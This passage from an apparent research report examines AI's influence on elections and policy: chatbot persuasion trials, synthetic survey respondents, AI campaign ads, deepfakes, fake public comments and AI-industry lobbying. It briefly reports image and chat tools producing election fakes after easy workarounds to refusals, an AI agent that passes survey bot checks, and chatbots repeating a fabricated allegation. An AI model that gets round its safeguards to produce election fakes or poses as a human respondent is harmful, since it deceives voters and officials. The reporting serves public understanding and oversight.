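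Vargiu and Nai report that three rounds of messages moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly a third of the shift remained a month later. The chatbots did more to win over opponents than to strengthen supporters. Polskie Radio reports that likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward Harris, and that the effects in the American trial were about four times those of video advertisements in earlier elections.

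Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the team found larger effects in Canada and Poland. It tested about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland around their 2025 national elections, and in many cases the chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more. According to Rand's figures in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one participant in ten in Canada and Poland reported a changed voting intention, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. The largest shift came in a trial with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs.

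One plausible reason for the pattern is familiarity. By the fall of 2024, Americans had been forming opinions of Trump for many years, while probably few people in Massachusetts had a settled view on psychedelics. The finding that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade is consistent with this explanation.

In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suspect that an imbalance in the models' knowledge explains the gap. Whatever the cause, two campaigns using the same AI model may not get the same quality of help.

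### From one conversation to an election

In all these trials, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. A campaign has to find voters and persuade them to talk to its chatbot, and most voters have little reason to do so.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to include this step. In their first experiment, 5,198 participants either talked with a chatbot about in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

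The researchers then looked for volunteers by buying ads on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with the AI. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 73 wrote at least two messages.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a large campaign could achieve. Suppose it shows that advertisement to 130 million American adults, about half of the total. At the observed rate 0.88% of them have a real conversation, which raises support by 13 percentage points, and 38% of the gain survives until election day five weeks later:

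130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 57,000 votes

That is about one vote for every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement. If the conversations took place ten months before the vote and only 14% of the effect remained, as in the 2026 trials, the gain would be about 21,000 votes. Either number could decide a very close race if all the votes were cast where they were needed, but a national campaign would spread them across the country.

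The estimate generously assumes that people who click on an advertisement respond like paid study participants. But it may be too low, because the experiments used older models and a weaker strategy. Chen and colleagues had instructed the chatbots to build rapport and listen actively, and the chatbots wrote fewer than 60 words per turn. In the later trials, long replies full of information worked better.

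Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on how much of the effect measured in a survey would persist in the real world. They asked 12 experts this question about advertisements, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of about 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the advertisements but assumed that the chatbot's whole effect would persist. With the median answer, persuading a voter by advertisement would cost about $7. It is reasonable to reduce the chatbot's effect by less, because someone who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start. But these figures can't establish that chatbots are cheaper.

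Reach is the smallest number in the multiplication and the most likely to change. In the earlier example, 52% of voters favor a strict AI law. If each conversation with an AI opponent of the law lowers support by 5 percentage points on polling day, more than 40% of voters must have such a conversation before the law loses its majority. An advertisement that attracts fewer than one person in a hundred can't reach that many voters. An assistant that people already consult every day could do so without advertising, if it argued for one side. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which such exchanges shifted people's political views. The effect per conversation may be smaller when nobody has told the assistant to persuade.

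The arithmetic also leaves out persuasion by the other side. If opponents of the law hold 60% of the conversations and supporters hold 40%, and both are equally persuasive, four-fifths of the effect cancels out and the 57,000 votes become about 11,000. Even that estimate assumes that one side's effect can simply be subtracted from the other's, but a voter who hears two fluent, contradictory chatbots might stop believing either. The trials above measured one persuader at a time, so they show what AI can do to an opinion when there is no opposing persuader. To estimate the net effect, researchers would have to let both sides use AI on the same people, preferably over weeks and amid ordinary news and conversation.

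### Letters to legislators

In the voice channel, AI has to pass for a citizen. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether it could. They had students write advocacy letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, some from the left and some from the right. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, on these letters and had it write more. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that they sent 32,000 emails, half of them written by the model, to more than 7,000 state legislators.

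Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators' offices answered letters written by humans and by machines. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports a difference of 2% overall, and none on three of the six issues. The gap would have been much wider if offices had been able to spot the machine letters and had chosen to ignore them.

A reply is a modest sign of influence, though. It means that someone in the office thought the letter worth answering, perhaps with a standard paragraph, but not that the legislator changed a vote. The experiment also didn't test volume. Each office received a handful of letters, while the air-quality board in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails on one proposal, and an official may react quite differently to that many messages.

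The experiment is outdated in other ways too. Kreps and Kriner needed student letters to train their model, whereas the Californian who typed fourteen words into a campaign website got back a finished letter containing an invented memory. Some legislators told Kreps and Kriner that they recognized fakes by the lack of local detail, or because they had so few constituents that an unfamiliar name stood out. But current models can add the name of a street or a school on request, and checking names doesn't help when the sender uses real constituents' names, as apparently happened in at least a few of the emails to the air board.

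Officials have also changed since 2020, when hardly any legislative office had reason to suspect that a machine had written a polite letter about taxes. Many now do, and their suspicion can reduce the influence of genuine letters even where nobody has sent a fake one. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study such effects in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, including what people do once they know that AI may have drafted a message. If suspicion is the larger effect, a new trial could find that human and machine letters get equal treatment only because officials ignore both.

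### Survey respondents who do not exist

Officials also learn what citizens think from polls, and many pollsters now recruit respondents online. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself and can pass the checks meant to catch bots. In the abstract of his 2025 paper, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he writes that researchers can no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

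A small number of such agents could change a poll's headline result. Suppose a poll of 1,500 people finds 52% (780 people) in favor of a strict AI law. If 61 synthetic respondents also enter the sample and all oppose the law, support drops to just below half. Politicians would then believe that the public had turned against the law, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Westwood's demonstration of a capability doesn't show how often anyone uses it. One study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, examined about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably containing machine-written text. It flagged around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. So the danger seems to depend a good deal on who supplies the sample. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat by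 conflating different risks.

Both replies have a connection to Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Prolific paid for the study of the 13 companies and supplied the detection tool, and one of Rothschild's co-authors works there. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected Rothschild's. These are reasons for caution, but they don't justify dismissing the replies. A detector can count only the fakes it recognizes, so these rates could also be too low.

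The dispute also affects the persuasion trials, because both Hackenburg studies and the survey experiments by Chen and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific. If some participants were AI agents, the trials partly measured how well one AI persuades another. Contamination at the lower rate could not explain the results, however. If 1% of participants were fake and each moved the full 100 points, they would add one point to the average, and the AI models moved it by about 13. The problem is more serious for a close poll on AI policy, where one or two points can decide which side can claim majority support.

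### When AI argues about AI

The circularity problem would be most direct if AI changed what people think about controlling AI. The main results above concern candidates, a ballot question on drugs, and broad sets of policy issues. They don't isolate AI regulation, so any estimate for it has to be inferred from other subjects.

AI regulation may be one of the easier subjects to move people on. In the 2026 trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Questions such as who should test a model before its release, or whether states may set their own rules, are new and technical, so they are more like the Massachusetts ballot question than a choice between Harris and Trump. But voters who feel strongly about AI and data centers, as many said they did in the midterms, could become as hard to move as partisans.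 People may also discount what a chatbot tells them about regulating chatbots, suspecting bias, though Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot persuaded just as well when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

Researchers could test this with existing methods by randomly assigning people to chat with an AI that argues for a strict AI law, an AI that argues against it, or a human who argues against it, or to have an unrelated chat. If the AI were no more persuasive about AI law than about housing or tax, AI policy would be no more exposed to AI persuasion than other policies are.

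Testing whether models favor their makers is harder. If a model criticized a strict law, that would not prove it favored its maker, because it might have picked up that view from its training text. A better test would be to ask each company's model to explain and give advice on a bill that some AI companies support and others oppose. If the models' advice matched their makers' positions on several such bills, chance and shared training material would be poor explanations. Researchers would then need to have people consult the different models and see whether their opinions of the bill moved apart.

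Even a small, unintended bias of this kind could shift public opinion. Suppose a company sells the same model to both sides of a referendum on AI, and each side reaches half of the voters. If the model moves people by 6 points when it argues against regulation and by 4 points when it argues in favor, average support for regulation falls by one point, even though both sides had equal access and budgets. The inaccurate claims in the candidate trials show that a model can serve one side worse than the other even under identical instructions.

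Hackenburg and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for at all. A campaign for a strict AI law might find that the best available model refuses to write its material, while its opponents get all the help they ask for. An experiment that counts only completed conversations would miss these refusals, so a test for bias has to record them too.

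## Observation: AI content in elections and public consultations

In a real campaign, unlike in these trials, nobody randomly assigns voters to see a *deepfake* (a realistic recording of something that never happened). The people who make deepfakes also often hide their involvement.

### The warnings of 2024

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. That January, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice, and within days the federal communications regulator banned AI voices from such calls. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, counted sixteen states that had passed laws on AI in campaigns, but concluded that AI had not defined the year. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them.

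Most American campaigns avoided conspicuous AI. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* reported that Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, had an AI system phone almost 1,000 voters in five minutes. Nearly all hung up within seconds. Three technology companies said that campaigns would buy their tools only if the public never found out. Digiday's *How AI shaped the 2024 election* (2024) reported that some smaller campaigns were already drafting advertisements with AI. Voters could not have known this from reading the advertisements.

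### Counting AI advertisements

By the last weekend before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 advertisements that sponsors had made at least partly with AI. The sponsors had spent over $187 million showing them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. That is an increase of more than 3,000-fold, but mostly because the 2024 figure was so close to zero. The count rose quickly through the year:

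| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Republican sponsors' share of ads | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The Wesleyan Media Project explained its method in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its researchers follow news reports about AI advertisements, search for advertisements that carry an AI label, and have student coders flag suspicious images for the team to check. The cost estimates come from AdImpact, a firm that monitors political advertising.

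This method is best at finding obvious fakes. No federal rule requires a label, and viewers can't tell whether AI produced a crowd in the background or a line of the script, so the project calls its total an undercount. The share of ads with labels is probably too high, because labeled ads are easier to find. The method could also explain part of the gap between the parties, if one used AI for outrageous attacks that journalists wrote about and the other used it for scenery.

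The total overstates AI's role in another respect, because it includes the full cost of an advertisement with one artificial handshake, although the handshake may have made no difference to the message. Sponsors had spent almost $3 billion on political advertising by 9 August, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), and figures from Wesleyan Media Project (2026) imply that Senate races added more than $900 million between Labor Day and 11 October. The $187 million for AI advertisements was therefore less than a twentieth of political advertising spending.

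State laws on AI in political advertising seem to have had little effect on labeling. In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the project's directors reported that 29% of the ads carried a label in states with such laws, and 32% in states without them. They note that the comparison is rough, because some laws cover only deepfakes of candidates, and Louisiana's took effect after the relevant ad had aired. Still, if the laws had worked well, the labeling rate should have been much higher in the states that had them.

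### Who ran them

Republican sponsors accounted for 83% of the spending in the September count and more than 90% in the end, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The party's Senate campaign committee used a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, to recite posts he had written years earlier. A spokeswoman said Democrats were panicking at "James Talarico's own words", but The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) noted that the fake Talarico also murmured "So true" in approval. In Michigan, Front Line Action, a committee aligned with Senator Ted Cruz, ran an advertisement with an AI label that showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". The Senate Leadership Fund put no such label on its fake of the Georgia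 Democrat Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026).

Republicans were targets too. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) described an ad that put Mike Mazzei, a candidate for governor of Oklahoma, cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Democratic sponsors ran 12% of the ads in the October count, and Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, often posted deepfakes that mocked Donald Trump. But Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) reported that most Democrats avoided the technique and attacked Republicans for using it. Talarico ended his ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I."

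The Wesleyan directors speculate that this gap exists because Democrats are generally more willing to regulate campaigns. A survey of political consultants in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to a moderate difference in attitude. Among consultants who work for Republicans, 68% thought it ethical to use a fully AI-generated ad with a label, compared with 56% of those who work for Democrats. Both parties had a financial motive to use AI. One maker of campaign ads said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

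### Whether the ads failed

Democrats won the midterms by a wide margin. El-Sayed and Talarico both won, and news reports concluded that the AI ads had not swayed voters. The evidence in the KPBS article, which NPR produced, is the election results and the opinions of a few strategists and voters. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the ads were often too absurd to work. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake", but could not recall what any of the ads had shown.

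These opinions are plausible, but strategists had told Reuters in March that the ads seemed effective. The results don't show whether the ads worked either, because the president's approval was low and voters were worried about the cost of living, so Republicans would probably have done badly whatever they broadcast. A candidate who lost by six points with AI ads might have lost by seven without them, or by five. If Talarico's victory showed that the ads failed, the Republican primary would show that they worked, since Ken Paxton won it after his side ran an AI ad of his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat.

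Campaigns may also turn to AI because they are already losing. Andrew Cuomo lost the Democratic primary for mayor of New York, then ran as an independent in the 2025 general election and released AI videos. Landymore ridiculed them in *Andrew Cuomo’s Extensive Use of AI Made His Campaign a Toxic Joke*. Because Cuomo had already lost the primary, his defeat in the general election is weak evidence of the videos' effect.

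Even a much better comparison of races would probably miss an effect of realistic size. Suppose that AI ads add half a percentage point to a candidate's vote, that sponsors choose races at random, and that results vary by about 5 points (one standard deviation) for reasons a forecaster can't predict. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need this many races in each group:

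2 × (2.8 × 5 / 0.5)² ≈ 1,570

That makes more than 3,000 races, about six times the number of House, Senate and governor's races in 2026. It is therefore fair to say that the ads did not visibly decide the election, but not that they were ineffective.

A campaign could learn more about an ad's effect by showing it on streaming television to randomly chosen households and surveying both them and households that did not get it. It could also check public records to see whether more people in the first group voted. Turnout may matter more than persuasion, since a New York University center suggests that AI ads are better at mobilizing supporters and raising money than at changing votes, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026).

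Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan directors, raises the further possibility that voters may recognize a video as artificial and still absorb its false claim, much as a cartoon can damage a politician even though nobody takes it literally (UA.News, *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads*, 2026). Candidates also lose time answering such claims, and neither harm depends on who wins.

### Foreign operations and elections elsewhere

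US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others tried to influence the midterms, apparently with little effect. Most operations could not find an audience, a problem AI doesn't solve by making posts easier to write. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they got came from within their own circles. CNA reported on Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation that in October 2026 was targeting the American, Israeli and forthcoming French elections at the same time. It used more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them, and more than 150,000 posts.

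*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that tried to reach the readers of real publications. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets before OpenAI stopped them. Most of the articles were about relations between the United States and Iran, so the midterms were at most a secondary target.

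Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fabricated news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, announcing that she had withdrawn. She won with 63% of the vote, so the video could hardly have changed the result. In a close race, though, a false withdrawal could lose a candidate votes without changing anyone's opinion of her. Officials sometimes judge online interference serious enough to act on, as when Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in 2024.

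We know only about the operations that somebody caught, and fewer people in the United States are now looking. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, said that the federal government had withdrawn much of the training and threat-sharing it used to provide to election officials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set up their own election teams, which leaves the public relying on AI companies to report how people misuse AI.

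### When a chatbot repeats a fake

One Russian operation did reach a large audience. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed victim falsely accused Talarico of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar lie about the Democratic vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024.

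The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI systems whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI summaries in Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* adds that Google's summary cited pages that did not mention the allegation.

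The article, by the former intelligence official Jessica Brandt, attributes the failure to a *data void*, the gap that exists when people search for a new claim before any reliable source has examined it. Search engines had the same weakness in the 2010s, but they returned a list of links, whereas a chatbot turns whatever it finds into an answer in its own authoritative voice. Brandt believes that chatbots gave the lie a much broader audience than a post could have reached, but her article provides no figures for this. NewsGuard's test showed how the systems answered its staff, but not how many Texans asked them the same question or what those people then believed.

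Surveys give only a rough idea of how many voters get election information from AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But a political consultants' foundation found that about 40% of the voters it surveyed had received election details through an AI search summary (The Standard, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections*, 2026). The two surveys measured different things, and people may not think of a summary above their search results as a chatbot. If the higher figure is right, a false summary can reach people who never decided to ask an AI about politics.

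Run for Something, a progressive group, has launched a service that monitors what language models produce about candidates and recommends ways to influence it. The Center for Campaign Innovation, a conservative group, studies which sources the models cite. Both activities are legitimate, but they could make it harder to tell whether a model's slant came from its developer or from a campaign that had learned to influence its output.

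### What chatbots refuse and what they make

Chatbots did much better with older falsehoods. Between February and August 2026, Brennan Center researchers gave six of them (Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Sonar) false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, in prompts modeled on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. None endorsed any of the claims, even under pressure, but they made smaller mistakes. For instance, when Claude rightly rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, it also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which is false.

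This fits the Talarico case. Journalists and courts have rebutted claims about rigged voting machines for years, so a model has plenty of reliable text to draw on, but it had almost none about an accusation invented the day before. Tests with familiar conspiracy theories will therefore overstate how well chatbots handle new lies in the last weeks of a campaign, when those lies do the most damage and there is the least time to correct them.

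Every image tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the images were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves. The results were much the same in a follow-up test after a California law began requiring companies to offer detection tools.

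Some refusals were easy to get around. The video tool Runway created a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, and Gemini put the ballots back on request. When the team repeated its tests in October, Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and drew cartoons instead of realistic scenes. Ahmed, who worked on the study, takes this as proof that modest changes can fix much of the problem. The repeat tests also show that safeguards can weaken or strengthen within months, at a company's discretion and in the middle of an election.

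The tests measured what the tools allow, not how many people used them to deceive. For most users, ordinary mistakes may matter more, because a wrong answer about a deadline can keep someone from voting. An audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which Bode and Groome summarize, found that answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly accurate 92% to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish than in English.

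### Comments under false names

In public consultations, investigators have to establish who wrote the comments and whether the comments changed the decision. They have had far more success establishing authorship, though even that can take years.

The best-documented flood of fake public comments is still from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission was considering repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. In 2021, after a long investigation that used subpoenas, New York's attorney general reported that most of the nearly 18 million fake comments came from two sources. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million in favor of repeal, many in the names of real people who had never agreed. One college student who opposed repeal submitted about 7.7 million under invented names.

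The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. The commission's chairman had announced his plan in the spring, before most of the comments arrived, and the commissioners approved it in December by three votes to two along party lines. But the fakes were mixed in with about four million other comments, and officials could not easily tell which comments came from people who cared about the issue, so the consultation failed as a way for citizens to be heard.

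Much less is known about the 20,000 emails sent to the South Coast air-quality board in 2025. Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of them. Three people told district staff that they hadn't written the emails sent in their names, but that isn't enough to estimate how many emails were false. The district could estimate that number by contacting a random sample of the senders. If 400 replied and 40 denied writing, the estimate would be about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600 emails. It would be too high if people whose names were misused were more likely to reply.

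The emails' effect on the board's decision is even harder to establish. The board rejected the fees by 7 to 5, so two members would have had to switch their votes for the fees to pass. Board members may have worried about the cost to households regardless of the emails, and many of the senders may have been genuine opponents. To show that false emails changed the outcome, an investigator would need to know how at least two members meant to vote before the emails arrived, and why they changed their minds.

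In both cases, the clearest wrong is the false signature. A resident who asks an AI to draft a letter, reads it and sends it has expressed her own view. A detector for machine-written prose would flag her letter and miss a forgery typed by hand. Checking with the supposed senders tests for false signatures more directly, but takes staff time, and an agency that receives millions of comments can check only a sample.

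### Doubting what is true

Fakes can also make people doubt real evidence. Researchers call the benefit to wrongdoers the *liar's dividend*. A politician caught on camera, for example, can claim that the recording is AI-generated. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Michigan, though thousands of people had attended. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication scholar in Singapore who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that the bigger threat was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot show.

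This harm directly affects democratic accountability, because citizens who can't agree that a recording is genuine can't hold anyone responsible for what it shows. Evidence that the harm is growing is still limited. According to KPBS, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. But people can be concerned about fakes in general without disbelieving a particular true recording, and some of that concern is sensible.

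FiftyPlusOne reports on an experiment by the consultants' foundation in which researchers added AI labels to a mix of real and fake campaign videos. Viewers trusted a video significantly less when it carried a label. Labels can warn people about fakes, but a mistaken or malicious label could also discredit a genuine recording.

To detect a loss of trust in real evidence, researchers would have to show people both real and fake material and repeat the test over several years. Suppose that people believe 80% of real videos and 40% of fake ones in the first year, and 60% and 20% four years later. The gap is still 40 points, so they have not become better at telling real from fake, and they now reject twice as many real videos. A study that used only fakes would miss this and show an apparent improvement, because people would be fooled by half as many.

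Such a study should also test denials by showing everyone the same authentic recording of misconduct and telling a randomly chosen half that the politician calls it an AI fake. If the denial protected the politician more each year, the liar's dividend would be growing. Survey researchers could do all this without help from the technology companies, but they would need the companies' data to learn how often people encounter such denials in ordinary life. Saifuddin Ahmed considers that dependence a problem in itself.

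## Lobbying and campaign money from the AI industry

AI companies can influence policy by lobbying legislators, hiring former officials and funding election campaigns. American law requires them to disclose much of this spending, so the records are fuller than those on deepfakes and fake comments. The records list what companies paid, but other evidence is needed to determine what they got in return.

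### How an industry captures policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence causing a policy that harms the public interest. This excludes lobbying that leads to a good law, as well as bad laws that legislators would have passed anyway. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, showing them a list of mechanisms and asking which mattered most in AI policy.

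*Advocacy*, meaning direct contact with policymakers, came up in 13 interviews. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023 and took part in 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered that year. The newsletter *The Influence Machine* puts federal lobbying by technology companies with major AI operations at over $100 million in 2025. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much more in public than in private.

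Lobbyists who once worked in government know which officials to contact. Chuck Schumer's top aide became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first forum on AI held by Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, took a stake in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The experts disagreed about whether such moves from government to industry were already a serious problem. Some expected more of them once AI laws took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules. An official who expects a job offer from an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

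Experts named *agenda-setting* most often, in 15 interviews. It works earlier, by influencing which questions policymakers discuss. A company that warns of losing a race with China doesn't have to dispute the details of any bill. It can also shift attention from the company that built a model to the businesses that use it, or offer its own voluntary safety policy as the template for a law. By the time the public sees a draft, the debate may be about terms the industry helped choose.

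Companies also control much of the information about their models, a point that came up in nine interviews. They can publicize helpful uses while withholding what went into the training data. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Academics could provide an independent check, but many depend on companies for money and computing power. This dependence matters even if no company bribes a researcher, because a company can fund people who already agree with it, which lets them do more research than its critics.

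Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors. The counts show which mechanisms experts considered important, not how much any mechanism changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts described donations and gifts as an important mechanism in only four interviews, but the interviews took place more than a year before the first big AI campaign committee was set up.

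Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The team had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports, mostly from the months around three international AI summits, and 64 of these reports contained at least one mechanism.

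That total depends on a broad definition. The list includes lobbying and bribery, but also exaggerating what a product can do, complaining about unfair rules and breaking existing laws, whether or not any policy changed as a result. Two readers labeled each article separately, and on 35 of the 100 they chose no mechanism in common until they discussed their differences. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the handpicked articles and 3% of the Reuters reports, so the results depend heavily on which articles are chosen. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation. Their most useful addition to the earlier list is a category for companies that disregard a law or interpret it in their own favor, because control of AI can fail in this way even after a legislature has passed a good statute.

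### Where regulators get their expertise

There is a good case for letting the industry take part. Regulators need to know how AI models work and fail, and the companies that build them usually know the most about this. Premise 2, that everyone bound by a rule should have a say in it, also covers companies and their employees. Excluding them would not make the process neutral either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, media companies, universities and many others, who could also try to sway a regulator. It adds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

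Critics answer that officials who know they lack expertise will get it from people with a stake in the result, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. Someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell the two apart. Critics therefore need to show only that officials lack another source good enough to check what companies tell them, not that officials should refuse to hear companies.

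*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 comments that organizations and individuals sent to federal agencies about 40 possible AI rules and requests for information. Comments from businesses cited less evidence than others of equal length, while universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material.

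The study doesn't rule out other routes, since a company can describe its own model without citing anything and the study doesn't cover private meetings. It also doesn't show whether the agencies used the evidence they received. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on federal rules in general that found businesses influence the final text more than other commenters do. If that also holds for AI rules, businesses have more influence despite supplying less evidence, so their influence probably comes from something other than the evidence in their comments.

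### Two networks of AI money

In the 2026 midterms, two networks of *super PACs* (independent campaign committees with no spending limit) fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, started in August 2025. Public First, which wants stricter ones, followed a few months later. Both networks promote AI and rely largely on technology money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
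|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit and date from the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided and committees had yet to file their final reports. The totals are also larger than the direct election spending in earlier records. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the same analysis, also reports $7.4 million that Leading the Future had spent on general-election races by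 26 October. Together, these come to about $58 million, half of the $117 million implied by the networks' totals. Late advertisements, state races, overheads and Public First's own general-election spending could account for some of the gap, but it would be wrong to treat the whole $117 million as spending on congressional elections.

Adding up the filings would overstate spending. According to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees. Counting both the transfers and the advertisements they paid for would count the same money twice.

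Citizens can't fully trace either network's money. A complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleges that two of Leading the Future's committees hid whom they were paying. Each allegedly sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies registered on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Public First's nonprofit arm doesn't disclose all its donors. Anthropic gave that arm $40 million on condition that it not use the money for elections, but such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigns.

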